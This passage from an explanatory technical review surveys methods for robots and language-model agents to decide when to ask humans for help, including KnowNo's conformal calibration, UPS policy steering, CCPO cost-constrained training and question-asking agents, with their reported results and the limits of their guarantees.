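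A single difficult step determines the score of a whole sequence, so the cut-off is lower than it would be for individual steps. The robot must also use this low cut-off at easy steps, where it may keep options that a higher cut-off would discard.

Sometimes several options are acceptable, such as when a person asks for a soda and would be happy with Coke or Sprite. In these cases, Ren and colleagues calibrate on the acceptable option that the model rates most probable. The multi-step guarantee holds only if the person also chooses that option, so the robot lists the options from most to least probable and asks the person to pick the first acceptable one. The robot may still ask when there is nothing to clarify, because a set containing both drinks has two options.

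### Tests in simulation

Ren and colleagues first tested KnowNo with a simulated arm that moves blocks and bowls on a table. They made the instructions ambiguous in three ways. Some used an unusual word for an object or colour ("receptacle" for a bowl), some gave a vague number ("a few blocks"), and some gave a vague position ("next to the green bowl", when the person had a particular side in mind). The language model was Google's PaLM-2L, and the comparison methods were:

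- **Simple Set**, which uses the same probabilities as KnowNo but adds options from the most probable downwards until their total exceeds the target;
- **Ensemble Set**, which does the same with the frequency of each answer over 20 differently worded prompts;
- **Prompt Set**, which asks the language model to list the options that might be correct;
- **Binary**, which asks the model whether it is certain or uncertain;
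- **No Help**, which always carries out the most probable option.

Simple Set assumes the model's probabilities are accurate. With a target of 90%, it would keep both microwave options in the bowl example, but their probabilities total only 0.85, so it would also add the plastic bowl in the recycling bin to get past 0.90. The person would have to read an option that KnowNo discards.

The experiments ran each method for 200 trials per setting, with a target success rate of 85%. KnowNo's success rates were the closest to the target overall, and the other methods missed it by more as the instructions became more ambiguous. Prompt Set did worst, with a success rate of only 35% on vague positions. KnowNo asked for help in 18% of cases with unusual words, 69% with vague positions and 79% with vague numbers.

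Two of the simpler methods were sometimes competitive with KnowNo. Binary did well at some success rates, but the user can't choose the rate. Ensemble Set reached high success with few requests for help when the target was modest, although it took 20 times as much computation. For some instructions, none of its 20 prompts produced the correct answer, so it gave that answer a probability of zero and couldn't reach the highest success rates however often it asked for help.

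### Tests on real robots

In the multi-step test, a robot arm sorted three toy foods onto two plates according to a simulated person's preferences. The prompt listed only some of these preferences, so the robot had to guess or ask about the rest. The target success rate was 75%. Simple Set offers no guarantee, so Ren and colleagues used simulation to find the setting at which it planned as accurately as KnowNo. They then ran each method 50 times on the real arm. In the table, plan success means that the robot chose the correct actions, and task success means that it also carried them out.

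| Method | Plan success | Task success | Average set size | Steps with a request | Trials with a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 58% | 92% |
| Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 72% | 100% |
| No Help | 41% | 38% | – | 0% | 0% |

KnowNo came within one percentage point of its target, while Simple Set needed a nominal target of 58% to get the same result. When Ren and colleagues set Simple Set's target to 75%, it asked for help in 87% of steps. KnowNo's advantage is clearer by step than by trial, where the difference between 92% and 100% is four trials.

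Someone has to be available almost all the time, because the robot asked for help in 92% of trials. Without help, it planned correctly in 41% of trials, so in roughly a third of all trials it probably asked when its own first choices would have been right. It still failed in about a quarter of trials, as the target allowed.

In the second test, a mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched things, put them in drawers or threw them away. The instructions included everyday requests, requests with an unclear "it", and potentially unsafe requests, such as to put the bowl in the microwave. The target success rate was 85%. Ren and colleagues repeated the planning part of this test, without the robot, using two other language models, an instruction-tuned version of PaLM-2L and OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

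| Method and model | Plan success | Task success | Average set size | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, PaLM-2L | 87% | 76% | 2.22 | 67% |
| Simple Set, PaLM-2L | 87% | 75% | 2.38 | 81% |
| No Help, PaLM-2L | 62% | 51% | – | 0% |
| KnowNo, instruction-tuned PaLM-2L | 86% | – | 1.86 | 67% |
| KnowNo, GPT-3.5 | 87% | – | 2.50 | 86% |

GPT-3.5 rated the options poorly, favouring the letters D and E and avoiding A and B regardless of what the options were. Plan success still exceeded the target, as the proof implies, but the robot asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

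A third test used two arms, each able to reach only part of the table, and all its instructions were ambiguous. The planner chose correctly in 84% of cases, one percentage point below the target, and asked for help in 92%. In ten trials on the real arms, the robot asked for help nine times and succeeded nine times.

The preprint claims that KnowNo reduces human help by 10–24% compared with the other methods. The conference version gives 10–15% in the introduction but 10–24% in the closing discussion. The 24% is the largest gap between KnowNo and Simple Set at any success rate in the most ambiguous simulated setting. On the two real robots, KnowNo asked for help less often than Simple Set by 14 percentage points per step in sorting and 14 points in the kitchen, or 17–19% of Simple Set's requests.

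KnowNo can ask for help often when the tasks are long and the model is small. In *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (2023), the developers of HERACLEs, a rival planner that first breaks a mission into small tasks, ran KnowNo with Llama 2-13b. Its help rates were 81% and 87% for targets of 90% and 95%. They attribute KnowNo's higher help rates than HERACLEs to its giving the language model the whole mission to plan, and they expect better models to need less help.

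### A guarantee about the average case

The guarantee holds on average over all scenarios, so it may not hold for a particular kind of scenario. Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate this with two groups of people, one nine times as large as the other. If the prediction sets always contain the correct answer for the large group and never do for the small one, overall coverage is still 90%.

The kitchen test shows how this could matter for safety. Its instructions were drawn equally from seven types, one of which was unsafe requests. A robot that mishandled every unsafe request and got everything else right would succeed in six of seven cases (85.7%) and meet the 85% target. Nothing suggests that KnowNo behaved like this, but the guarantee doesn't rule it out.

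Angelopoulos and Bates describe a partial remedy in which a separate threshold is calibrated for each group. Dividing the 400 examples among seven types of instruction would leave about 57 for each. The robot would also have to recognise each instruction's type, and a planner that gives the metal bowl a probability of 0.41 may not recognise an unsafe request. A guarantee for every individual input is impossible without further assumptions.

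The guarantee also doesn't specify how often the robot is right when it acts without asking. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) shows that, for problems with two possible answers, coverage doesn't determine how often a system commits to one answer or how often those commitments are wrong. In the kitchen, KnowNo's planner acted alone in 33% of cases and failed in 13% of all cases. If all the failures happened when it acted alone, it was wrong in 39% of those cases. If they all happened when it asked for help with a set that lacked the correct option, it was never wrong when acting alone, and the person stopped it each time it failed. The first possibility is much more dangerous, but the same guarantee holds in both cases. Zwart recommends measuring such rates on a second labelled set that wasn't used to choose the threshold.

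KnowNo can fail to ask when an instruction is ambiguous, as one of Ren and colleagues' examples shows. A person says "put the soda in the drawer", and the kitchen has a top and a middle drawer. KnowNo's set contained only one option, putting the Coke in the top drawer, so the robot didn't ask. The person meant the top drawer, so this counted as a success. Ren and colleagues attribute the single option to the language model's bias toward top drawers. If the person had meant the middle drawer, the robot would have used the wrong one without asking. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes KnowNo as bounding the risk of task failure "without verifying individual actions".

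### New situations, perception and execution

The proof assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. This was true in the experiments because a program drew both from the same list of scenes and instructions, but it may not hold in a home. Suppose the prediction sets contain the correct option for 98% of clear instructions and 72% of vague ones, and the calibration set has equal numbers of each, which gives 85% coverage overall. For a user whose instructions are vague nine times out of ten, coverage is below 75%, and the method does not warn the user of this distribution shift. Ren and colleagues envisage a robot collecting its calibration set in the home where it will work, with the resident stating what they meant. This fits the threshold to one household, but only while the resident's habits stay the same.

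The guarantee also covers only the choice of action. It assumes that the text description of the scene is correct and that the robot can carry out the action it chooses. Ren and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. If the camera system missed the metal bowl, the description given to the language model would include only one bowl, and nothing in it would support keeping a second option.

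The experiments avoided some of these problems. In the sorting test, the object detector had trouble telling the toy peanut butter from the meat patty, so Ren and colleagues kept such items in separate scenes. They also stuck clear tape on the doughnut and the waffle so the suction gripper could hold them. In the kitchen test, the robot followed a prepared script to put the plastic bowl in the microwave, and the object locations were assumed to be known.

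Only about 86% of the kitchen robot's physical actions succeeded, which explains why its plan success rate was 87% but its task success rate was only 76%. The planner met the 85% target, but a user who asked for an 85% success rate would have seen the robot fail at almost a quarter of its tasks.

### A person who always answers correctly

Coverage implies task success only if the person chooses the correct option whenever the set contains it, supplies the action when the correct option is "not listed here", and stops the robot when the set is wrong. In the preprint, Ren and colleagues list this assumption among the limitations and suggest modelling human error in later work. In the proceedings version, they state it beside the proof but not in the discussion of limitations.

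Even a fairly small rate of human error can break the guarantee. If the person in the kitchen test chose wrongly one time in ten, plan success would fall from 87% to about 81%, below the target. A more cautious threshold could lower success further, since it would send more decisions to the same person.

KnowNo estimates neither the helper's chance of success, *e*, nor the cost of asking, *c*, in the inequality *e* − *c* > *p*. The robot asks whenever its prediction set contains more than one option, so it asks a distracted child as often as an attentive adult. A designer with a perfect helper and a fixed target success rate doesn't need either number, but if the helper is sometimes wrong or absent, the designer needs at least *e*.

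The usual measurements can also miss a bad question. *Introspective Planning* (2024), which presents a later planner and compares it with KnowNo, gives an example in which a person asks for a soda and the robot's prediction set contains Coke, Sprite and an apple. The robot asks, and the set includes what the person wants, so the trial counts as a success, even though the question is poor because an apple isn't a soda. *Introspective Planning* also measures the share of prediction sets that contain an option that conflicts with the instruction.

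### Small sets are not the same as few requests

Ren and colleagues say that KnowNo achieves its success rate with "minimal help", meaning the smallest average number of options in the prediction set. This follows from an existing theorem, but only if the language model's probabilities are the true ones. GPT-3.5's clearly weren't, because it preferred certain letters. The coverage guarantee holds without this assumption.

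Even when the theorem applies, it doesn't guarantee the fewest interruptions. Suppose that for three instructions, one planner produces sets of 1, 1 and 4 options and another produces sets of 1, 2 and 2. The second planner has the smaller average, 1.67 compared with 2, but it asks twice and the first asks only once. If interruptions are the main burden on a person, as Singh and colleagues assumed when they set Ask4Help's penalties, the first planner is better.

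In the kitchen results, the average set shrank from 2.22 options to 1.86 with the instruction-tuned version of PaLM-2L, but the robot asked for help in 67% of cases with either model. The reduction came mostly from sets of three or four options becoming smaller, so the person had fewer options to read when asked.

Ren and colleagues suggest changing the method to produce as many single-option sets as possible. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (Wang, Sun and Dobriban, 2025) develops a score with this aim. In tests on image classification and multiple-choice questions for language models, the score made single-option sets more frequent, in some cases by over 20%, while the average set size hardly changed. The coverage guarantee still holds because it applies to any score that the designer fixes before calibration. But the single option can still be wrong, so a robot that asks less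 often under the same guarantee may also make more of its mistakes without asking anyone.

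## Conformal methods for choosing among several kinds of help

When KnowNo's robot is unsure, it can only show the person a list of options. This doesn't help when the robot knows what the person wants but can't do it, a case that KnowNo's guarantee excludes by assuming that the robot can carry out any step it chooses. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) presents uncertainty-aware policy steering (UPS), a method for robot arms that distinguishes unclear instructions from missing skills. If the instruction is unclear, the robot asks a question. If it lacks the skill, it asks a person to correct its movements by hand, and later learns from the correction.

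### Options drawn from what the robot can do

The robot's basic skill is a diffusion policy, a network trained on demonstrations that generates movements with some randomness, so two attempts from the same position may end differently. Policy steering means sampling several movements and letting another model pick one. In UPS, this takes four steps:

1. The base policy proposes ten sequences of movements.
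2. A world model, which is a network trained to predict what the cameras will show, works out where each sequence leads. The base policy plans only a short stretch at a time, so the program feeds the last predicted image back to it and repeats until the outcomes are different enough to compare.
3. A Gemini model describes each predicted outcome in a sentence, such as "The robot inserts the block into the back right hole." The program merges descriptions that mean the same and adds the option "none of the above".
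4. A second Gemini model, the verifier, gives each option a probability, and the program keeps those above a calibrated cut-off.

If the remaining set contains one movement, the robot carries it out. If it contains several options, the robot asks a question, rewrites the instruction to include the answer and runs the verifier again. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks for a physical correction.

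Every UPS option except "none" is the predicted result of a movement the base policy has just proposed, whereas a language model writes KnowNo's options. The calibration examples contain samples from the same policy, and the correct label is "none" when no sample does what the person asked. The cut-off therefore depends on both the verifier and the base policy, so a different policy would need a different cut-off.

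### Scoring every correct option

The new score function differs from KnowNo's when an instruction has several correct answers. Suppose a person says "move the cup to a bin", and the verifier gives the left bin 0.55 and the right bin 0.25. KnowNo scores the example by its most probable acceptable option, which gives 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. UPS uses the least probable one, which gives 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Over a whole task, the score is

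*s* = 1 − the smallest probability of any correct option at any step.

High scores in the calibration set lower the cut-off. KnowNo's score ensures that the prediction set usually contains at least one acceptable option, while the UPS score ensures that it usually contains all of them. When it does, both bins are in the set, so the robot has to ask the user instead of choosing for them. KnowNo's robot chose for the user when it put the soda in the top drawer. A lower cut-off also makes the robot ask more needless questions.

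To limit these, Yuan and colleagues also change how the verifier arrives at its probabilities. Vision-language models are overconfident when they rate the options directly. Suppose the instruction is "Put the block in my dominant-hand side hole" and all ten samples put the block in the right-hand hole. A model that rates the options directly strongly favours that hole and overlooks the possibility that the user is left-handed. UPS instead has the model list the possible intentions *θ*, estimate how probable each one is, and rate the options separately under each. The program then combines the results:

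P(option) = Σ P(option | *θ*) × P(*θ*).

If the model assigns probability 0.85 to the user being right-handed and 0.95 to the matching option under each intention, the right-hand hole gets 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.815. "None of the above" gets the remaining 0.185. With a cut-off of 0.15, both options stay in the set and the robot asks. If the user turns out to be left-handed, "none" should be the only option left on the second pass, and the robot requests a correction.

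### What the coverage guarantee implies

The proof is the same as KnowNo's, but uses the new score. If the target is 85%, the set has at least an 85% chance of containing every correct option at each step where the robot consults the verifier. The guarantee assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks, and that the predicted outcomes and their descriptions are accurate.

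According to Yuan and colleagues, the theorem ensures that the robot takes the right action or chooses the right kind of help in 85% of scenarios. Coverage alone guarantees slightly less, because a set that contains all the correct options may also contain wrong ones, so *Introspective Planning* counted such cases separately. If the correct label is "none" but the set also contains the right-hand hole, for example, the robot asks a question when it needs a correction. This wastes the person's time but doesn't cause a wrong action.

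The calibration set is also small, with 80 tasks compared with KnowNo's 400. The paper's formula sets the threshold at the 69th smallest score, and coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about four percentage points. In their appendix, Yuan and colleagues say they follow KnowNo in using a guarantee that holds for the calibration set actually drawn. At KnowNo's 99% confidence, that guarantee would require a threshold at the 76th smallest score, which would raise average coverage to about 94% and lead to more questions.

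### Results on three tasks

The researchers tested UPS on one simulated task, fitting a square nut over a peg, and two tasks with a real robot arm. The real arm had to put a cup into a bin marked "clean" or "dirty" and insert a table leg into one of two holes. Half the instructions were clear and half ambiguous. The test instructions came from the same list as the calibration instructions, so the assumption that both share a distribution held by design.

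Forewarn, an earlier steering system, has a verifier but no calibration. The other two methods compared, HG-DAgger and EnsembleDAgger, have no verifier and learn from corrections. In HG-DAgger, a person watches every attempt and takes over when they see fit. In EnsembleDAgger, the robot requests a takeover when several copies of its policy disagree, much as Da Silva and colleagues' agent asked for help when its value estimates disagreed. Each percentage in the table comes from 20 trials, so one trial counts for five percentage points.

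| Method | Nut, clear | Nut, ambiguous | Cup, clear | Cup, ambiguous | Table leg, clear | Table leg, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 45% | 25% | 35% | 35% | 30% | 30% |
| EnsembleDAgger, after learning | 45% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 30% | 35% |
| HG-DAgger, after learning | 60% | 45% | 50% | 55% | 30% | 40% |
| Forewarn | 65% | 25% | 80% | 50% | 65% | 40% |
| UPS, questions only | 60% | 55% | 85% | 65% | 70% | 55% |
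| UPS, after learning | 70% | 65% | 90% | 80% | 75% | 70% |

When instructions are clear, most of the improvement over the base policy comes simply from having a verifier, which Forewarn also has. Calibration matters when instructions are ambiguous. In those cases, UPS finished 30 points ahead of Forewarn on both tasks with a real robot arm. Half of that gain came from asking questions and half from learning.

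Yuan and colleagues report that their score reached at least 85% coverage, with the best balance on all three tasks between coverage and how often the robot asked questions. Ideally, the prediction set would have two options for an ambiguous instruction and one otherwise. A verifier that reasoned step by step before rating the options often rated clear instructions as ambiguous too, and the robot then asked in nearly 100% of cases. When another method of building the sets made them smaller, coverage fell sharply.

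The final success rate averaged 85% on the cup task, matching the target, but only 72.5% with the table leg and 67.5% with the nut. The paper calls these results "slightly lower" and attributes them to the world model, which has trouble predicting what happens when objects touch. KnowNo had a similar gap between choosing the right step and completing it. UPS can detect that a skill is missing only if the world model predicts the failure.

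### Counting the person's effort

The researchers measured human effort as the share of a task's steps in which the person intervened.

| Task | UPS | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nut (simulated) | 0.058 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Cup | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Table leg | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |

EnsembleDAgger requests the most help because disagreement between movements doesn't always mean the robot needs it. For example, a robot may be undecided between several good ways to grasp a cup.

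These figures depend on counting a question as one step, on the grounds that answering is easier than steering a robot arm. By contrast, Singh and colleagues set Ask4Help's penalty for interrupting someone equal to that for 100 steps of help. Since UPS replaces many physical corrections with questions, a larger penalty for interruptions would shrink its lead, which is already only one percentage point over HG-DAgger on the table-leg task. However, HG-DAgger's figure leaves out the time the person spends watching.

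### How corrections change the policy

When only "none of the above" remains, the robot picks one of its ten sequences at random and starts executing it, while the person corrects the arm with a hand-held controller. The corrections train a residual policy, a small network that takes the camera images and the base policy's action and predicts the adjustment a person would make. A classifier learns when to apply the adjustment, and the base policy stays frozen.

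In the next round of use, the program adjusts half of the ten samples when the classifier indicates that adjustment is needed, and leaves the other half alone. This preserves what the robot could already do. The DAgger baselines used residual policies trained on the same number of corrected attempts, but had difficulty adding new behaviour without losing the old. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the DAgger policies pushed the robot toward one way of doing the task, such as always using the same hole.

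### Whether the guarantee survives learning

The calibration remains valid while the robot is collecting corrections, because its policy doesn't change. Once the residual policy is added, the samples lead to different outcomes, and where the right answer used to be "none", it may now be a movement. The 80 calibration tasks reflect the old policy, so the new cases aren't exchangeable with them and the proof no longer applies.

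The researchers address this by recalibrating the verifier after training the residual policy. This restores the guarantee if the new calibration tasks use samples from the new policy. For each task, someone has to mark the correct options at two or three points, and the robot has to carry out a correct movement to reach the next point. Another 80 tasks would require labeling 160 to 240 decisions, and the effort figures above don't include any of this work.

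Recalibrating the verifier also does not improve the world model. The labels record which descriptions fit the instruction, not whether the described outcome would actually happen. For the real arm, the world model learned from 100 demonstrations and 250 runs of the original base policy. Unless it is retrained too, it may predict the adjusted movements less accurately, and the coverage figure would not show this.

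The cup results are consistent with this concern, though they don't prove it. Before learning, the robot succeeded in 30 of 40 trials, rightly asked for help in 6, asked needlessly in 1 and acted wrongly in 3. After learning, it succeeded in 34, acted wrongly in 6 and never asked for help. Although it completed more tasks, its rate of correct decisions, counting justified requests, fell from 90% to 85%. The three additional wrong actions could easily be due to chance.

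### Training a policy under a conformal constraint

UPS trains first and calibrates afterwards. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (Si, Jang and colleagues, 2025) builds the reliability target into the training. Its method, CCPO, answers questions with a small language model and a larger, more expensive one, GPT-4o. In each round, the small model writes out its reasoning and an answer. GPT-4o judges the answer and supplies its own if it disagrees. It does not reason at length, which keeps the fee low because reading text costs much less than writing it. A small network then accepts either model's answer or starts another round, for at most four rounds.

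The network gives each of these three actions a probability, and the system follows every action above a threshold. If it both accepts an answer and continues, it collects more than one answer, up to eight in all. Training minimises the fees while keeping the share of covered questions at the target. After each question, the threshold moves. With a 90% target, a miss loosens it nine times as much as a success tightens it, so it settles where about one question in ten is a miss. (The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, apparently by mistake.)

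During training, this rule gives the right long-run coverage if the questions are independent draws from one distribution and the network converges. To avoid relying on convergence, Si and colleagues freeze the network after training and recalibrate it on 200 new questions. The final guarantee is therefore the standard one from conformal prediction for a fixed policy, and it holds for questions from the same source.

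The guarantee is weaker than "90% correct". A question counts as covered if the set contains the right answer, or if no sequence of actions would have produced it. If 20% of questions were too hard for both models, the system could meet a 90% target with the right answer in its set only 70% of the time. The sets also contain more than one answer on average, and unlike KnowNo, the system has no person to choose among them.

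The table shows results for a 90% target with LLaMA-2-7B as the small model. Costs are total GPT-4o fees on the test questions, with the small model counted as free to run.

| Method | HotpotQA: cost, coverage, answers | MMLU: cost, coverage, answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone, deciding when to stop | 827¢, 90.8%, 2.39 | 105¢, 96.0%, 1.39 |
| Fixed uncertainty thresholds | 9.2¢, 92.3%, 2.00 | 17.0¢, 92.0%, 2.00 |
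| Trained policy, no calibration | 4.7¢, 83.2%, 1.00 | 9.2¢, 70.0%, 1.00 |
| Trained policy, calibrated afterwards | 7.8¢, 90.5%, 2.19 | 22.3¢, 90.2%, 4.20 |
| CCPO | 6.6¢, 90.2%, 2.35 | 7.9¢, 92.0%, 2.14 |

HotpotQA's questions require facts from several Wikipedia pages, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Training with the constraint cut costs by 16% on HotpotQA and 64% on MMLU compared with calibrating afterwards. With the newer LLaMA-3.2-3B as the small model, the savings were only 12% and 11%. The advantage also depends on a strict target. On HotpotQA with an 80% target, CCPO and the fixed thresholds both cost 4.6 cents, had similar coverage and gave a single answer.

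### Limiting how often an agent misses useful help

KnowNo, UPS and CCPO all control how often the right answer is in a set. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, control a different error, acting alone when help would have improved the answer. They treat people, tools and other information sources alike as support for an agent that makes the final decision.

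In each case, the agent would give answer *Y*<sub>0</sub> without help and *Y*<sub>1</sub> with it. Let *g* = 1 if help would turn a wrong answer into a right one, and 0 otherwise. The missed-support error is the probability that the agent doesn't ask, given that *g* = 1. The aim is to ask as rarely as possible while keeping this error below a chosen level *α*. If the probability that *g* = 1 were known for every case, the best rule would be to ask whenever that probability exceeded a fixed threshold. This probability depends on the helper as well as the agent.

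In practice, the agent must estimate the probability with a score and learn the threshold as it goes. It finds out whether help was useful only when it asks, so if it never asked about apparently easy cases, it would never discover its mistakes there. The agent therefore asks whenever the score is above the threshold, and in a randomly chosen share *μ* of the cases below it.

The threshold moves only when help turns out to have been useful. Suppose *α* = 0.3, *μ* = 0.1 and the step size is 0.05. If the useful help came in a case above the threshold, the threshold rises by 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015, so the agent asks slightly less. If it came from a random check below the threshold, the threshold falls by 0.05 × 10 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.3. The factor of 10 compensates for the agent checking only one in ten cases below the threshold. Training the score on the same feedback can reduce the number of requests,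 but the guarantee doesn't depend on it.

### A guarantee without a fixed distribution

With high probability over the algorithm's own random choices, the missed-support error is at most *α* plus a margin that shrinks as useful cases accumulate. This guarantee makes no assumption about where the cases come from, so it holds even if the questions become harder over time or the helper gets worse. It therefore avoids the weakness that UPS has after each round of learning.

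The margin shrinks slowly, though. With *μ* = 0.1, a step size of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the formula gives a margin of 69 percentage points after 1,000 cases in which help was useful, so it guarantees almost nothing. After 100,000 such cases, the margin is 6 points. In experiments with all 12 combinations of three models and four tasks, the error approached its target much sooner than this worst case implies.

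The tasks were medical diagnosis with optional test results, questions about tables with optional database queries, household planning with optional details of the home, and competition mathematics with optional hints. The hints came from a DeepSeek model and the other information came from data sets or tools, so no people took part as helpers.

Kiyani and colleagues first let each model decide when to ask. The last column below is a comparison calculated from their figures. A model that asks at random in 47% of cases misses 53% of the cases where asking would help.

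| Model and task | Help was useful | Model asked | Useful help missed | Missed if asking at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, diagnosis | 10.6% | 23.4% | 70.8% | 76.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, diagnosis | 34.1% | 47.1% | 52.8% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, diagnosis | 20.3% | 54.0% | 27.6% | 46.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, mathematics | 16.8% | 28.4% | 71.4% | 71.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, mathematics | 4.2% | 65.4% | 14.3% | 34.6% |
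| Qwen-2.5-7B, table questions | 24.0% | 76.4% | 10.8% | 23.6% |

Qwen's decisions on mathematics and household planning were no better than asking at random, and neither were Gemini's on diagnosis. Gemini did much better than random on mathematics, but it asked for help in 65% of cases, while help was useful in only 4%.

The researchers then set *α* to each model's own rate of missed help and measured how often the algorithm had to ask to match it. With a score learned from a numerical summary of the question, the algorithm needed fewer requests than the model made on its own in all 12 combinations. With a learned correction to the model's stated confidence, it needed fewer in 11. Stated confidence alone was unreliable and sometimes led to far more requests. Matching Qwen on diagnosis still means missing 71% of the useful help, and a user who wanted to miss less would have to accept more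 requests.

The method also needs to know, after each request, whether the help improved the answer. In their experiments, Kiyani and colleagues checked this against the data sets' correct answers. Where no answer key exists, they suggest counting help as useful whenever it changes the agent's answer, provided the helper is reliable.

Even with an answer key, the missed-support error includes only the cases that help would fix, not those it would spoil. In the inequality *e* − *c* > *p*, the difference *e* − *p* is the share of cases that help fixes minus the share it spoils. When Qwen received the extra medical information in every case, its accuracy went from 37.4% to 36.9%. The information corrected 10.6% of all diagnoses, so it must have spoiled about 11.1%. Asking every time would have brought the missed-support error to zero, yet it would have done slightly more harm than good, even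 before subtracting the cost *c*.

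## Language-model agents that learn to question people

KnowNo's robot shows the person a list of options, and VNLA's agent can only signal that it needs help. A language model can write its own questions, so it can ask about anything. *Asking Before Acting* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to build an agent around this ability. In one demonstration, an agent has to pack items in an office. It asks about the person's preferences, then asks where the notebook is and goes straight there instead of searching the room.

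Their formal model starts from a family of decision processes that share the same states and actions but differ in a hidden context *c*, such as where things are or what the user prefers. An agent would normally discover the context by trial and error. Chen and colleagues add every possible question to the set of actions *A* and every possible answer to the set of states *S*:

*A*′ = *A* ∪ {questions} and *S*′ = *S* ∪ {answers}.

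If the agent takes a physical action, the world changes as before. If it asks a question, the next state is the person's answer, which depends on *c*.

This definition doesn't stop the agent from asking needless questions, so it has to learn restraint from examples. In the simpler version, called ABA, the prompt contains one or two worked tasks with short reasoning before each question. For example, the agent needs the notebook and doesn't know where it is, so it has to ask. For long tasks, too few examples fit into the prompt, so Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on 500 to 1,500 demonstrations. They added exercises in which the model answers whether it has already seen the notebook, and where, so that it learns to check its history before asking anyone.

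On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, ABA with GPT-3.5 succeeded in 85% of unfamiliar tasks. ReAct, a standard method in which the same model reasons and acts but doesn't ask questions, succeeded in 65%. ABA also needed about half as many physical actions (6.3 compared with 13.1). Much of this gain comes from having an informant, because a second language model answered ABA's questions using a list of where every object was.

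A test with a simulated robot arm gives better evidence that the agent can skip unnecessary questions. The arm had to put coloured blocks on matching bases, but nothing showed which colour belonged to which base. The agent could ask about one base at a time and was allowed one fewer question than there were bases, so it had to work out the last colour by elimination. With four bases, ABA succeeded in 90% of 20 trials and ReAct in 5%.

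Real people answered the agent's questions only in a small demonstration. The agent completed three everyday tasks, such as preparing a room for someone to relax, while a volunteer carried out its instructions.

### Questions of intent and questions of method

An agent that packs a bag may ask what to pack or how to fold a suit. What to pack is a question of intent, or what the user wants. The user can answer it without any skill, and nobody else can answer it better. How to fold a suit is a question of method. Anyone can get the answer wrong, and the user may not know it at all, so the agent needs an expert. A question about where the notebook is falls between the two, since anyone who knows the office can answer it but may misremember.

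The difference affects *e*, the helper's chance of being right, in the inequality *e* − *c* > *p*. When the question is about intent, *e* is normally close to 1, so the agent can focus on its own uncertainty and the burden of asking. This isn't always safe, because users can contradict themselves, as some did in *PersonaCUABench*. When the question is about method, *e* depends on the helper's skill.

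### Learning to ask which cup

*Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* covers only questions about what the user wants. A user tells a simulated robot to bring "the cup", but the home contains several cups and the user wants a particular one. The robot explores with its camera and, at each step, either chooses one of 116 ready-made skills, such as picking up an object, or writes a question. It may ask only whether the object is of a certain colour or type, is in a certain place, or is a certain size. The user replies yes or no.

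The robot's policy is a small multimodal model with 0.5 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning. At each step, the reward is the sum of

- 10 for completing the task;
- 2.5 for reaching a subgoal, such as picking up the right cup;
- 1/*K* for a useful question, where *K* is the smallest number of questions that identifies the object;
- −0.05 for each question beyond the request budget, which is *K* by default;
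- −0.01 for the step itself.

The difficulty is deciding which questions are useful. If four cups of different colours stand on the same table, asking "is it the red cup?" helps, but asking "is it on the table?" doesn't. The researchers used a large language model, Llama-3, to judge this. Before training, Llama-3 read a text description of the home with the target object marked, and listed the subgoals and every sequence of questions that would identify the object. The training program then compared the robot's behaviour with these lists. Llama-3's output also supplied the user's answers, so the model didn't have to run during training.

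The researchers tested the robot in homes it hadn't seen, first on familiar kinds of task and then on new ones that required more questions. For example, it might have had to tell two objects apart in training and three or four in the new tasks. The table also gives the number of questions as a multiple of the minimum.

| Agent | Familiar tasks: success | Questions | New tasks: success | Questions |
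|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, full text description, examples | 96.2% | 2.3 | 94.7% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o, text description of what it has seen, examples | 61.8% | 3.2 | 49.2% | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o, camera images | 25.2% | 1.9 | 19.8% | 1.1 |
| Small model, trained on demonstrations | 48.2% | 1.5 | 34.1% | 0.8 |
| Small model, reinforcement learning | 89.8% | 2.6 | 65.2% | 2.5 |

GPT-4o did almost perfectly when it had a complete description of the home, so its trouble in the other rows came mainly from exploring and recognising objects. Among the agents without that description, the one trained by reinforcement learning outscored the next best by 28 points on familiar tasks and 16 on new ones. The abstract gives margins of 40.3 and 19.1 points, which don't match these results. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model might do much better from camera images.

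The trained robot asks about two and a half times as many questions as necessary. This is unsurprising, since an extra question lowers the reward by only 0.06, while success adds 10. Leaving aside subgoals and discounting, an extra question increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of success by more than 0.6 percentage points. The researchers also report a score that divides success by one plus the number of missing, surplus and irrelevant questions. On new tasks, the robot succeeded more often than GPT-4o with a partial description but questioned less economically, so their scores were nearly the same (32.4% and 32.2%).

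Removing parts of the reward showed that the robot didn't learn to ask good questions from the outcome alone. With a reward only for success, it never asked and never succeeded. With rewards for success and subgoals but none for questions, it asked 3.8 times the minimum number on familiar tasks and succeeded in 34.9% of them. A program that picked a cup at random and moved it without error succeeded in 37.3%, so the robot's questions didn't help it. AFK needed its bonus for the same reason. Llama-3's lists are harder to exploit than that bonus, because the reward for questions stops once the robot has asked *K* useful ones.

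The tests used a simulated user instead of people. It always knew which cup it wanted and never misunderstood a question. A person might reply "the one I had this morning", which the robot was not trained to interpret. The researchers restricted the questions so that they could check each one reliably, and they expect a language model's rewards to be less accurate when users and robots can talk freely.

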